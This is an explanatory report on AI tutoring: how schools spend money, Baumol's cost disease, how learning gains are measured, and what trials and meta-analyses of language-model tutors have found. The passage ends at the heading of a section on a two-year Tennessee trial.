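# AI tutoring: the evidence on student learning and the effect on the cost of education

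## What teaching costs and how learning gains are measured

AI tutoring uses artificial intelligence to give students individual help with their learning. An AI tutor is software built on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and can hold a conversation. It is designed for teaching, so it usually gives hints and asks questions instead of giving answers. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Doubao uses the same technology but is not designed for teaching. Interest in AI tutors comes from the fact that one-to-one tutoring by an adult is among the most effective ways to teach but also among the most expensive, because each hour of the adult's time serves only one child.

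Software might change the cost of learning by explaining things to students, prompting them to practise, helping human tutors, or taking over some of teachers' current work. How much this could matter to a school depends on what the school spends its money on. Students benefit according to how much they learn, which researchers report in units that need a little explanation.

### Where the money goes

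Public schools in the United States spent $869.6 billion on day-to-day operations in the 2023–24 school year, or $17,644 per pupil, according to the federal government's annual school finance report, *Revenues and Expenditures for Public Elementary and Secondary Education* (Moore and Nelson, 2026). The figure excludes new buildings and interest on debt. Salaries ($466.0 billion) and benefits such as pensions and health insurance ($201.7 billion) made up 76.8% of the total, or about $13,500 per pupil. Spending varied widely by state; Idaho spent $11,167 per pupil and the District of Columbia $31,887.

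Staff take a still larger share in England, where mainstream schools spent 52% of their money on teaching staff and 29% on support staff in 2023–24, according to the Department for Education's *Schools' Costs 2025 to 2029* (2026). Schools maintained by local councils spent £8,213 per pupil in 2024–25, according to the Department's *LA and school expenditure*. That figure excludes academies, which are state-funded schools outside council control. Across the rich countries of the OECD, teaching staff alone account for 58% of spending in public schools on average, though the OECD's *How are countries balancing teaching staff compensation with broader education investment?* gives a range from under 45% to over 75%.

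These shares limit how much cheap technology can save a school. Learning resources other than computer equipment made up 4.2% of English schools' spending, and energy 2.3%. A school that got all its books and worksheets free would save about 4% of its spending. Large savings would have to come from changing how schools use adult time. Without that change, students would have to learn more from the same amount of adult time.

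### Cost disease

Teaching keeps getting more expensive, and a large wage bill alone does not explain why. The American economist William Baumol offered an explanation in the 1960s, now called cost disease. His standard example was a string quartet, which needs the same four players and the same number of minutes to play a piece as it did two centuries ago. Yet the players' wages have risen many times over, because wages have risen everywhere else.

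Suppose a factory worker and a teacher each earn $60,000 a year. The factory worker makes 600 chairs a year, so the labour in each chair costs $100. The teacher has 20 pupils, so the labour in a year of schooling costs $3,000 per pupil, as much as the labour in 30 chairs.

If better machines then raise the factory worker's output by 2% a year for 35 years, it doubles to 1,200 chairs a year. The factory can now pay the worker $120,000 while the labour in each chair still costs $100. The school has no such machines, but it also has to pay $120,000, because its teachers would leave for the factory if they still earned $60,000. Each teacher still has 20 pupils, so a year of schooling now costs $6,000 in labour per pupil, as much as the labour in 60 chairs, even though nobody at the school has become worse at their job.

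The cost of teaching per pupil equals the teacher's wage divided by the number of pupils per teacher. If wages grow by 2% a year and class size stays the same, that cost also grows by 2% a year.

Schooling in this example costs 5% of a worker's wage at both the start and the end, so it has not become unaffordable. Teaching has become more expensive relative to chairs, but a country that is growing richer can keep paying for it. The example also assumes that pupils learn no more per year than they used to. If they learned twice as much, the cost of a given amount of learning would not have risen.

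Recent figures from England fit this pattern. The Department for Education estimates that the cost of employing a teacher rose by 6.7% in 2025–26 and the cost of a member of support staff by 6.3%, while other costs rose by 2.0% per pupil. One year is a poor test of a theory about decades, and two unusual changes widened the gap that year. A rise in the payroll tax on employers accounts for 1.7 percentage points of the increase for teachers, and a fall in energy prices held other costs down. Without these changes, the cost of employing a teacher would have risen by roughly 5% and other costs by roughly 3%.

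The main objection to Baumol's account is that schools have also chosen to buy more adult time for each pupil, through smaller classes and more non-teaching staff. If the imaginary school had cut its classes from 20 pupils to 15 over those 35 years, a year of schooling would cost $8,000 at the end, and $2,000 of the $5,000 increase would come from the decision to shrink classes.

Some evidence supports this. Moore and Nelson report that American spending on support services for students, such as counselling and health, rose by 5.4% after inflation in a single year, while spending on instruction rose by 2.4%. Pay pressure that affects all staff equally cannot easily explain that gap. In England the Department for Education adds 0.8% to mainstream schools' costs in 2025–26 for growth in provision for special educational needs, on top of any increase due to pay and prices. Schools can also end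 up with more teachers per pupil without choosing to. The department expects pupil numbers to fall by 1.1% that year but the number of teachers needed to fall by only 0.7%, because a class that loses one child still needs a teacher.

*K-12 Education Spending Spotlight 2025* (2025), from the Reason Foundation, an American think tank that campaigns for school choice, reports that benefit spending per student rose 81.1% after inflation between 2002 and 2023, while salary spending rose only 7.7%. Benefits are part of the cost of employing a teacher, so their growth is consistent with Baumol's explanation of rising costs. But some pension contributions pay off past shortfalls in funding earlier staff's pensions and don't pay for current teaching.

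Both explanations can be true, since staffing costs equal pay multiplied by the number of adults, and a year or two of figures is not enough to determine how much each contributed to the long-run increase. Their relative importance matters for AI because a technology that lets each adult do more in an hour would directly address the problem if wages are the main cause, but if schools' choices are the main cause, they may well spend whatever they save on more adults.

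### Reading a result

Tutoring is the most extreme case of cost disease, because each tutor teaches only one pupil or a few at a time. Whether it is worth the money depends on how much the pupils gain.

Researchers usually state learning gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out students' test scores are. They take the average score of the students who received help, subtract the average score of those who did not, and divide by the SD. On a test with an average of 500 and an SD of 100, a gain of 10 points is 0.1 SD, which moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. A gain of 0.3 SD would move the same student to about the 62nd.

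If students chose whether to use a tool, a difference in scores is weak evidence that the tool helped, since the students who used it may have been more motivated to begin with. In a randomized trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets the tool. With enough students, the two groups will be similar on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute a later difference in scores to the tool.

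Trials randomize which students are offered a tool, but not all of them use it, so one trial can yield two quite different estimates of the tool's effect. Suppose a school offers tutoring to 100 students, 50 turn up, and those 50 gain 0.2 SD each. Averaged over all 100 students, the effect of assignment is 0.1 SD, while the effect on participants is 0.2 SD. If the offer did nothing for those who stayed away, researchers can calculate the effect on participants by dividing the effect of assignment by the share who took part. They cannot simply compare the 50 who came with the students who had no offer, because keen students are more likely to come, which would bias the comparison.

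*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online-learning charity Khan Academy. In the trial's second year, assignment raised mathematics scores by about 0.08 SD (nearer 0.06 SD per school year over the whole trial), while the estimated effect of a full year of participation was 0.14 SD. Part of the difference between the two second-year figures arose because students left the remedial programme as they improved, and so stopped using the software. A district that buys the software for everyone should expect a gain of around 0.08 SD, but the 0.14 SD estimate is more relevant to a parent who can make sure that a child uses it.

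In trials of AI, it also matters whether students could use the AI during the test. If they could, their scores measure what they and the software can do together. An unassisted test, which students take without AI, shows what they have learned.

### Human tutoring as the benchmark

The best-known and largest claim about tutoring comes from "The 2 Sigma Problem", a 1984 essay by Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago. Bloom claimed that tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations (the "2 sigma" of the title), enough to lift an average student to the 98th percentile. The problem was that no society could afford a tutor for every child, so Bloom wanted researchers to find cheaper methods that worked nearly as well. Technologists have been trying to do so ever since. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, called his 2023 talk about AI tutoring "The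 Two Sigma Solution".

Von Hippel's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024) found that Bloom's claim of a two-standard-deviation gain from tutoring rested almost entirely on the dissertations of two of his students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They taught probability to fourth and fifth graders and map-making to eighth graders for three weeks. They randomly assigned pupils to a tutor, an ordinary class, or an ordinary class with extra quizzes and corrections, which Bloom called mastery learning. The tutored pupils finished two standard deviations ahead of those in the ordinary class.

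The tutored pupils received more than tutoring, however. When one scored below 80% on a unit quiz (90% in Burke's study), the tutor went over the mistakes and the pupil took another quiz. Pupils in the ordinary class did not get this extra work, which by Burke's account took about an hour a week. Pupils who had the quizzes and corrections but no tutor finished about 1.1 SD ahead of the ordinary class, which leaves about 0.9 SD of the tutored pupils' lead attributable to the tutor.

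Even 0.9 SD overstates the benefit of tutoring, because the test covered only the unfamiliar topic that the pupils had just studied for three weeks. It is much easier to raise scores on such a test than on a broad examination that draws on years of schooling. Von Hippel cites a 1982 review in which Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik pooled 65 tutoring studies. The average effect was 0.84 SD on narrow tests that researchers wrote for their own studies and 0.27 SD on broad standardized tests. Only one of the 65 studies found an effect of two SD, and a 2020 review of 96 randomized studies found no effect that large.

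Later reviews have found average effects far below Bloom's number. Loeb and Robinson, in *Tutoring*, put the range across reviews at 0.29 to 0.37 SD, which would move an average student to between the 61st and 64th percentiles. This is still very large by the standards of education research, since most things schools try produce effects of 0.1 SD or less, according to a review that von Hippel cites.

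The average effect in past tutoring trials may mislead a school district, because most of the trials were small. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024), a working paper that led to a June 2026 article in the *Review of Educational Research*, pooled 265 randomized trials and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. But 59% of the trials covered programmes with fewer than 100 students, where the average was 0.55 SD. It fell to 0.32 SD for programmes with 100 to 399 students, 0.25 SD for those with 400 to 999, and 0.14 SD for those with 1,000 or more. When the researchers kept only American programmes and standardized tests, the averages for the two largest size groups were 0.21 SD and 0.16 SD. The estimates for programmes with 1,000 or more students are uncertain, because only nine of the 265 trials covered programmes of that size. They also matter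 most for policy, because the researchers estimate that about three-quarters of American public school pupils attend districts where a tutoring programme would have to serve at least 1,000 students.

The simplest explanation for the smaller effect in large programmes is that they deliver less tutoring. The University of Chicago Education Lab (2025), working with the research organization MDRC, ran a large randomized trial of tutoring after the pandemic and found that students gained on average but got far less tutoring than they needed. According to The Hechinger Report, 9,000 students were offered tutoring and 11,000 were not, and the gain in 2023–24 was worth one or two months of extra learning. Each minute of tutoring seemed to help as much as in earlier research. "You spend less, you get less dosage, you get less learning gains," Monica Bhatt, one of the researchers, told Chalkbeat in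 *The rise and fall of high-dosage tutoring*. Dosage means how much of a programme a student actually gets. High-dosage tutoring, with one student or a very small group several times a week for months, often costs several thousand dollars per student per year, and districts that spread the money thinly were buying less intensive tutoring.

Kraft and colleagues found some support for this view. The largest programmes planned 27 hours of tutoring per student, compared with 39 in programmes with 100 to 399 students, and were less likely to tutor one to one. Differences in design explained roughly 30% of the decline. That may be an underestimate, because the researchers could count only planned hours, and students often miss sessions. The researchers also looked at recent American trials of programmes that met in person during the school day, at least three times a week, in groups of three or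 fewer and with a set curriculum. After they excluded extreme results, the effect in these trials did not decline with size up to 1,000 students.

Lost tutoring time is probably not the whole explanation. Nashville's public schools hired their own teachers to tutor more than 4,000 students, who attended often. Reading scores rose by 0.09 SD, and mathematics scores did not rise. Low attendance cannot account for this result, though the evidence is weaker because the study was not a randomized trial.

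Small programmes may do better partly because they reach the students with the most to gain. In the trials that Kraft and colleagues pooled, small programmes served noticeably more English learners and special education students. Some of their advantage may also be an artefact of measurement. Struggling students tend to have similar scores, so the gain is divided by a smaller SD when a trial enrols only them. If their SD is 50 points and the whole population's is 100, a 10-point gain is reported as 0.2 SD instead of 0.1 SD. Journal articles reported an average gain of 0.45 SD, compared with 0.22 SD in other papers. This could mean that disappointing trials are harder to publish, although other checks for such bias found little evidence of it.

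The human benchmark for an AI tutor in a large school system is therefore a gain of around 0.15 to 0.2 SD on a standardized test. Large tutoring programmes have achieved gains of this size in randomized trials, which is a tenth or less of the 2 SD that Bloom reported.

### Practice software, and what a language model adds

Computer-assisted learning gave schools a cheaper substitute for tutors long before language models. This practice software sets a problem, marks the answer at once, shows a hint if the answer is wrong, and picks the next problem based on how the student is doing. Oreopoulos and Low put its usual effect on mathematics at 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations, with larger gains where it replaced especially weak teaching.

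Some researchers rate the more elaborate versions, called intelligent tutoring systems, much higher. Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, cites a 50-study review, which concluded that such systems can match human tutors. Oreopoulos and Low cite the same review but interpret it as showing gains similar to those from other practice software. The type of test probably explains much of this disagreement, as it did with Bloom. A school held accountable for its standardized test results is safer relying on the lower range.

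The weakness of the older software is its feedback, because someone has to write every hint in advance. If a student works out 3/4 + 1/2 and types 4/6, the software can mark the answer wrong and show the hint for that problem, such as a reminder to find a common denominator. The developers may have written a hint for this mistake if they foresaw it, but they cannot foresee every mistake, and the student cannot reply that the hint makes no sense.

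A language model can generate a response to a student's specific mistake. If a student adds 3/4 and 1/2 and gets 4/6, the model can infer that the student added the tops and then the bottoms. Its reply might be a question about whether 4/6 is more or less than 3/4. Adding a half should give a larger number, so a student who notices that 4/6 is less has found the error without being told the answer. If the student writes back "I don't get why it's less", the conversation can continue from there. Burns adds that a model can respond to open-ended work such as an essay, which rule-based systems handled badly, and that developers no longer have to write every question and hint in advance. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of serving one more student, is small. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of their whole programme at about $15 per student per year.

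AI tutors often come inside practice software, which can make their effects hard to separate in a trial. If one group gets practice problems with an AI tutor and the other gets neither, a gain of 0.1 SD might come from the conversation or from the practice. A gain of that size is well within the range that practice software achieved without any conversation. To isolate the language model's effect, researchers have to give both groups the same problems and let only one group talk to the tutor.

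## How AI tutors teach, and what short trials have found

The language model in an AI tutor runs inside ordinary software, which controls what text the model receives, which problems the student works on and when the student moves on. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 88 studies, describes the combination as a loop in which the tutor estimates what the student knows, chooses a response to suit, and updates the estimate from what the student does next. Each step can go wrong, and often no one notices, because the model's reply reads just as smoothly when it is based on a bad guess.

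### One wrong answer, step by step

A pupil is working out the area of a triangle on a worksheet. The triangle has a base of 6 cm, a height of 4 cm and a sloping side of 5 cm, so its area is ½ × 6 × 4 = 12 square centimetres, but the pupil types 15.

The software now sends the model a block of text, which usually contains the developers' instructions (for example, to give hints and hold back the answer until the pupil has made a real attempt), the problem, a worked solution, the conversation so far, and sometimes a summary of the pupil's earlier work. The model has only this text to work from, so if the description of the triangle omits the sloping side, it can't work out where 15 came from. The worked solution matters too, because a model that gets the area wrong will tell pupils with the right answer that they are wrong. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, only 20 built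 an explicit estimate of what the student knew, and 14 of those used it to choose a later response.

Next, the model has to work out what the pupil did wrong. The pupil may have used the sloping side in place of the height, since ½ × 6 × 5 = 15. But 6 + 4 + 5 is also 15, so the pupil may have added up every number in the picture. A pupil who used the sloping side knows the formula and needs to learn what "height" means, while a pupil who added the numbers may not know what area is. A hint based on the wrong explanation will be useless, however clear and friendly it is. It would be better for the model to ask how the pupil got 15, as a good human tutor would. Adak and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Borchers and Shou, in which language models adjusted their teaching only a little in response to information about a student's errors.

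Suppose a pupil calculates the area of a triangle as 15, half of 6 times 5, but has used a sloping side as the height. The tutor could give the answer, explain that the height must meet the base at a right angle, or ask which line in the drawing does so. Designers of AI tutors mostly prefer to ask, because it leaves the pupil something to work out. The most common failure is giving the answer away. Developers train language models to be helpful, so a pupil who keeps typing "just tell me" may be given it. Training a tutor to get students to the right answer quickly makes this worse, since the quickest way is to tell them.

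Holding back the answer can also be a mistake. In the November 2026 edition of Stanford University's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe a trial by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students. Some received the correct answer and an explanation straight after each attempt, while others first got encouragement, prompts and hints. The students who got the answer at once scored higher on the later test, although those who got hints felt more independent and reported more mental effort. These were adults learning a principle about multimedia design, so the result may not apply to a child learning geometry, but it is a reason not to assume that hints are always good teaching.

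Once the pupil reaches 12, the software has to pick the next problem. It could set another triangle with a sloping side, a harder one whose height falls outside the triangle, or a new topic. Simple systems follow a fixed list. Others use Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from the 1990s that keeps a running estimate of the probability that a student has mastered a skill. Suppose the estimate starts at 50%, and the software assumes that a pupil who has mastered the skill still slips on 10% of problems, while a pupil who has not will guess right on 20%. After one wrong answer, the probability of mastery is

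(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.11

One wrong answer cuts the estimate from 50% to 11%, and a second cuts it to below 2%, not counting anything the pupil learns in between. Because the method records only right or wrong, it treats a pupil who mistyped 12 as 21 the same as one who has no idea what area is. A language model can use much more of what the pupil writes, but its estimates are harder to check and may not stay consistent. In one study that Adak and colleagues cite, AI Spanish tutors told to keep to a learner's level drifted away from it in long conversations.

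A developer could fix many of these faults and still not know whether students learn more. Of the 88 studies, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, for instance by asking experts to rate the replies. Only 10 measured learning in real people, and one tested whether it lasted or carried over to new material. Adak and colleagues point out that some of the other studies never set out to measure learning. But the quality of a tutor's conversation is a poor measure of how much students learn. One AI tutor in their survey, Ruffle&Riley, held students' interest better than reading did but produced no significant short-term advantage in learning.

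### A physics course at Harvard

The best-known trial that measured learning took place in a Harvard physics course in autumn 2023. Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller, who teach physics there, built a tutor on one of OpenAI's GPT models and wrote detailed instructions for each lesson, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). They published the final paper in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

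The trial used a crossover design, so each of the 194 students learned both ways. In the first week, one group had a lesson in class while the other worked through a parallel lesson at home with the AI tutor, and the following week they swapped. On the test after each lesson, students averaged 4.4 with the tutor and 3.6 in class. The researchers also reported that students learned about twice as much with the tutor, which implies an average of about 2.8 before the lesson and gains of about 1.6 with the tutor and 0.8 in class.

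The class was a strong comparison. Students worked in groups with an instructor's guidance instead of listening to a lecture, a method called active learning, and Miller described the course as already "very, very well taught".

Harvard students who agree to join a study are probably keener than most, so the result is weak evidence of how a reluctant 13-year-old would do alone at home. Their keenness does not bias the comparison, because the same students were taught both ways. The scores come from tests tied to each lesson, so they do not show whether the lead lasted until the final examination. The study also covered only two lessons, which Kestin and Miller had prepared with great care, and the tutor was still a novelty.

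The two lessons also differed in more than the use of AI. Students with the tutor worked alone and at their own pace, and the researchers attributed the result to pacing and personal feedback. A good set of interactive exercises could also let students set their own pace, without a language model. Still, the trial is good evidence that a carefully prepared AI lesson can introduce new material to able students better than a good class does. Kestin argued for using AI this way, to prepare students for class and free class time for harder work.

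### An hour with a human or an AI tutor

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment run in summer 2026, compared AI tutors with human ones. It randomly assigned 2,383 adults, mostly aged 18 to 23, to spend an hour typing to one of 13 AI tutors, talking to an expert human tutor by video, or watching educational videos on other subjects. The tutoring was for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Everyone took a 27-question test before the hour and a different one after it, without help. The AI tutors worked unsupervised, whereas in an earlier British trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025), human tutors checked every message before sending it.

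Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, which amounts to between one and a half and two extra correct answers. They improved by 0.6 points less than students with a human tutor, with an uncertainty range from 2.2 points worse to 1.0 point better. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that AI and human tutoring were equivalent overall and on the mathematical questions, but not on the verbal questions alone.

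The researchers counted any difference smaller than 4.1 points as "equivalent", a generous margin given that the whole benefit of AI tutoring was 6.2 points. A tutor could lose almost two-thirds of that benefit and still count as equivalent. The pooled result was much tighter than the margin required, so it is reasonable to say that AI tutors came close to human ones in this setting. The six individual models that passed the same test were each tested on less data.

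The researchers also acknowledge that no group spent the hour working through practice problems alone, so the experiment does not show how much the conversation added. The participants were adults, whom the researchers paid and tested immediately afterward. Handshake AI, which funded and ran the study, works in the AI industry.

Experts who compared the models' lesson plans and practice problems clearly preferred some models to others, but students learned about as much from several models ranked low on teaching quality as from the human tutors. Faster replies may be part of the explanation. On the mathematical questions, students whose tutor replied faster sent more messages, those who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right improved more. These are correlations, and they did not appear on the verbal questions. Accuracy also varied. Students disputed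 the answers to about 11% of the mathematical practice problems that GPT-5.4 mini set, although a dispute does not prove that the model was wrong.

### Choosing the next problem

The order of practice problems may not matter much over a single hour, but it might over a whole course. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order separately, in a trial that ran from January to June 2025 in a Python programming course at ten Taipei high schools. All the students had the same lessons and the same tutor, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Only the method of ordering their practice problems was randomized. In the comparison group, problems went from easy to hard in a fixed sequence within each module. In the other group, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem from four levels.

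A beginner's program hardly ever works the first time, often because of a punctuation mistake. Ordinary knowledge tracing records only whether an attempt is right or wrong, so it would have registered no learning in this course. Chung and colleagues instead estimated where each student started, how fast they learned, and the highest level they could reach with unlimited practice. They based these estimates on a language model's analysis of the student's attempts and conversations with the tutor. The model distinguished serious attempts from those that only changed the layout, and students who asked for explanations from those who asked for answers.

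The algorithm keeps a set of possible descriptions of the student, such as "slow start, fast learner", and gives more weight to those that fit the latest evidence. It then simulates many sequences of problems, finds the one that should lead to the best performance, and assigns the first problem in that sequence. After the student solves it, the algorithm repeats the whole calculation.

At the end of the course, students took a written exam in person without digital devices. Those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher, with a standard error of 0.067 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.28 SD. The analysis covered 770 of the 1,047 students who joined. The researchers excluded students who dropped out, cheated or followed a version of the programme that was not comparable. Similar numbers dropped out of each group, which makes it less likely that the exclusions produced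 the result.

Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Students with the adaptive sequence solved nearly the same number of problems as those without it, but appear to have spent longer on them and made more attempts. When Chung and colleagues controlled for this extra effort, the effect almost disappeared. This is only suggestive, because effort was not randomly assigned. If the extra effort does explain the gain, students needed more study time but no more teaching time, and the algorithm helped mainly by keeping beginners working on problems they could manage.

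Everyone had an AI tutor, so the 0.15 SD is the effect of adding better sequencing, not of having an AI tutor. It is about as large as the gain from human tutoring in the biggest American programmes. A school that already has an AI tutor might therefore get more from improving the order of its exercises than from improving the tutor's conversation.

Chung and colleagues write that the 0.15 SD gain equals six to nine months of schooling "by some estimates". They use a World Bank method that divides an effect by the amount students typically learn in a school year. They take that amount to be 0.20 to 0.30 SD, the rate in countries such as the United States and Finland. Dividing 0.15 by 0.30 gives half a year, and dividing it by 0.20 gives three-quarters of a year.

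The conversion to months of schooling does not suit a Python exam, although the division is correct. A year of school adds only 0.20 to 0.30 SD to broad skills because students have been building those skills for many years. More than half of the students in Taipei were beginners at Python, and a few months of lessons must raise a beginner's score on a Python exam by much more than that. The conversion would also mean that reordering the exercises added six to nine months of learning to a five-month course. Chung and colleagues say that the figures may differ between subjects. It is safer to say that the gain would move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile of the class.

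### Why the published averages are so large

Gains of this size are much smaller than the averages in many research reviews. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one estimate, and researchers presented two at the American Educational Research Association's meeting in April 2026. *Are We Overestimating the Power of Generative AI?* put the average effect of generative AI at 0.69 SD. *Generative AI in Education* put it at 1.19 SD, which would lift an average student to the 88th percentile. Khanmigo raised mathematics scores by less than 0.1 SD over a full school year in Tennessee.

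Some of the gap comes from which outcomes the studies measure. The 0.69 SD average across 56 studies combines academic performance with anxiety, motivation, engagement and creativity, so it does not measure learning alone. Narrow tests also inflate the averages, as they did in older research on human tutoring, and a two-week study can hardly use broader ones.

In some studies, students can still use the AI when researchers measure their performance. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which novice programmers did better with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but not when they repeated the tasks without it about a week later. The trial would look like a success in a meta-analysis that included only the assisted result.

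Comparison groups are often weak or badly described. *ChatGPT in Education* checked some of the experiments behind another large meta-analysis for three things: a description of what the AI group did, a description of what the comparison group did, and a valid measure of learning. Only a small minority had all three. Without those descriptions, nobody can separate the effect of the AI from that of extra practice.

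Publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successes and drop failures, is especially misleading when studies are small. Chung and colleagues examined 44 studies of ChatGPT and learning and found that the typical one had about 36 students in each group. At that size, a result is statistically significant by the usual standard only if the measured effect is about 0.47 SD or more. If the true effect were 0.1 SD, roughly one such study in 17 would reach significance by chance, and each of those would report an effect more than four times too large. If only those studies were published, readers would conclude that the technology was powerful. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* pooled 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias.

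People also often attribute large effects to short studies, and the evidence for this is less clear. Novelty could inflate the results of a one-week study, and students could lose interest over a year. But the 0.69 SD meta-analysis found larger effects in programmes of ten weeks or more. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics, also found that effects grew with time. It estimates 0.39 SD for one hour of use and a further 0.14 SD for each doubling, which would give about 0.81 SD at eight hours and 1.1 SD at 32. Nothing like that happened in Tennessee. The longer studies in the pool probably differed from the shorter ones in other ways, such as how much the teacher was involved. The researchers examined these features one at a time, so they could not separate their effects.

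*LLAMA LIMA* is the most useful of these reviews because it is a meta-analysis that researchers update every two months. The sixth version, from November 2026, covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants. The average effect was 0.52 standard deviations (SD), with a plausible range of 0.32 to 0.72. In the 12 studies that randomized individual students, the average was 0.35 SD, but the data were too limited to show that study design explained the difference.

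The effect seemed to depend heavily on whether AI was added to a teacher's lessons or replaced the teacher. It averaged 0.68 SD when both groups had a teacher and one also had AI, but 0.09 SD when AI replaced the teacher. Only four studies made the second comparison, and the range of uncertainty included harm. Strohmaier and colleagues suggest that teachers keep students thinking and check what the AI produces. Adding almost any well-planned activity to ordinary lessons may also help, in which case the 0.68 SD would not be due to the AI alone.

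Their own test gave slight evidence against publication bias. Correcting for it left the average almost unchanged at 0.50 SD, but the corrected range was 0.00 to 0.72. Other teams' corrections made a bigger difference. For example, Strohmaier and colleagues report that Boolzen and colleagues' average for science, technology and mathematics fell to 0.08 SD after correction.

They also describe a widely cited meta-analysis by Wang and Fan, which reported large benefits from ChatGPT in 2025. Six days after it appeared, another team published a reanalysis of the same data that pointed to substantial publication bias, but the reanalysis got far less attention. The journal retracted the original in April 2026. Chung and colleagues took their figures on study size from the retracted meta-analysis, although a count of participants is less likely to be wrong than a pooled effect. *LLAMA LIMA* has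 also made corrections, and in November it removed one study that had reused another group's data without acknowledgement.

A school district should put little weight on an average of 0.69 or 1.19 SD. Even the 0.52 SD in *LLAMA LIMA* comes from mostly modest studies in which a teacher was present and students were tested soon afterwards. That result shows that generative AI can help students learn mathematics, but the large school trials are a better guide to how much a district would gain.

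### What Stanford's reviewers found

Another approach is to keep only the studies that can show cause and effect, without averaging their results. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues did this in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (March 2026) and found 20 such papers among more than 800. None of the 20 tested the effect of AI on students in American schools. In the November update, Walker and colleagues added 32 of the 868 papers that had since entered the database, bringing the total to 52.

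Students themselves used the AI in 42 of the 52 papers, up from 14 in March. Five of the new studies took place in American schools. Most involved college students, and science and computing were more common subjects than mathematics or reading. The database consists largely of papers that have not been peer reviewed, and a language model did the initial screening, so the reviewers may have missed some good studies.

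In March, Fesler and colleagues judged that AI reliably improved students' work while they had access to it, but that results on later unassisted tests were mixed. They also thought that tools designed for teaching showed more promise than general-purpose chatbots. Newer studies make that second judgement less certain. In an earlier trial in Türkiye by Bastani and colleagues, students did better with a tutor that gave hints than with an ordinary chatbot, but in Cao and colleagues' study, students did better when they got answers at once. In a German trial with 241 pupils in grades 7 to 9, adding prompts about motivation or study strategies to a GPT-4o chatbot did not improve learning.

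General-purpose chatbots can also help. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it, with or without generative AI. Those who used AI knew more about the topic both right afterwards and a week later. Walker and colleagues suspect that how students use an AI tool matters more than what kind of tool it is. Asking for an explanation seems to help more than asking for finished work, but researchers have not yet tested this by assigning students to do one or the other.

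Other study tools made no difference. At a German university, 50 student teachers analysed physics data with either a chatbot or a spreadsheet. Those who used the chatbot enjoyed it more but learned no more than those who used the spreadsheet. Several of the new studies found the same pattern, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way for a school to judge an AI tutor.

A few design features look promising, including the adaptive sequencing from Taipei and a rule that students must answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. In an American middle-school trial that added an AI tutor to mathematics practice software, students did significantly better on the material they had practised only when the software applied this rule, and there was no significant overall improvement on a later test. In the American studies where gains lasted, the follow-up came three days to a week after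 the lesson. Walker and colleagues found no evidence that could show whether gains last longer.

### How old the tested models are

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. The Harvard tutor ran on a GPT model from 2023. The Taipei trial and both German studies used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Of the 37 studies in *LLAMA LIMA*, 28 used technology from 2024 or earlier and one used technology from 2026. StudentBench is the main exception, as it used models such as GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Cao and colleagues also used a newer model, GPT-5.

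Newer models are much better at mathematics. Strohmaier and colleagues note that later versions of ChatGPT had mostly overcome the mathematical weaknesses discussed in a February 2025 review. A current tutor should therefore make fewer mistakes in its worked solutions and be better at explaining how a pupil reached a wrong answer. If an old trial found no benefit because the tutor often made mistakes in the mathematics, it is weak evidence about the tutors schools can buy now.

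It is less clear that better models have led to more learning. In *LLAMA LIMA*, the average effect was 0.42 SD with technology from 2022, 0.52 SD for 2023, lower for 2024, and 0.74 SD for 2025. The rise in 2025 is encouraging but rests on eight studies, and *LLAMA LIMA* describes the evidence for a trend as inconclusive. StudentBench allows a more direct comparison, because its students used different models during the same summer. Students gained about as much with GPT-5.5 Pro, which took 31 seconds to reply on average, as with the much faster Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemma 4 31B, a small model that anyone can download, was among the six models that passed the test of equivalence with human tutors. In an hour of test preparation, at least, the model's capability does not seem to have limited how much students learned.

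Old trials are still useful evidence about problems that come from the student or the lesson. A model that is better at geometry still cannot make a pupil ask it a question, and it can write a more convincing answer for a pupil who only wants to copy one.

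## Whether students use an AI tutor when they have one

In the short trials, researchers asked students to work with an AI tutor, usually for an hour or a lesson. When a school buys access for a whole year, pupils and teachers decide each day whether to use it. Oreopoulos and Low studied use under these conditions in a trial of Khanmigo in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. They believe their trial is the largest and longest experiment with an AI tutor in public schools.

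### Two years in Tennessee

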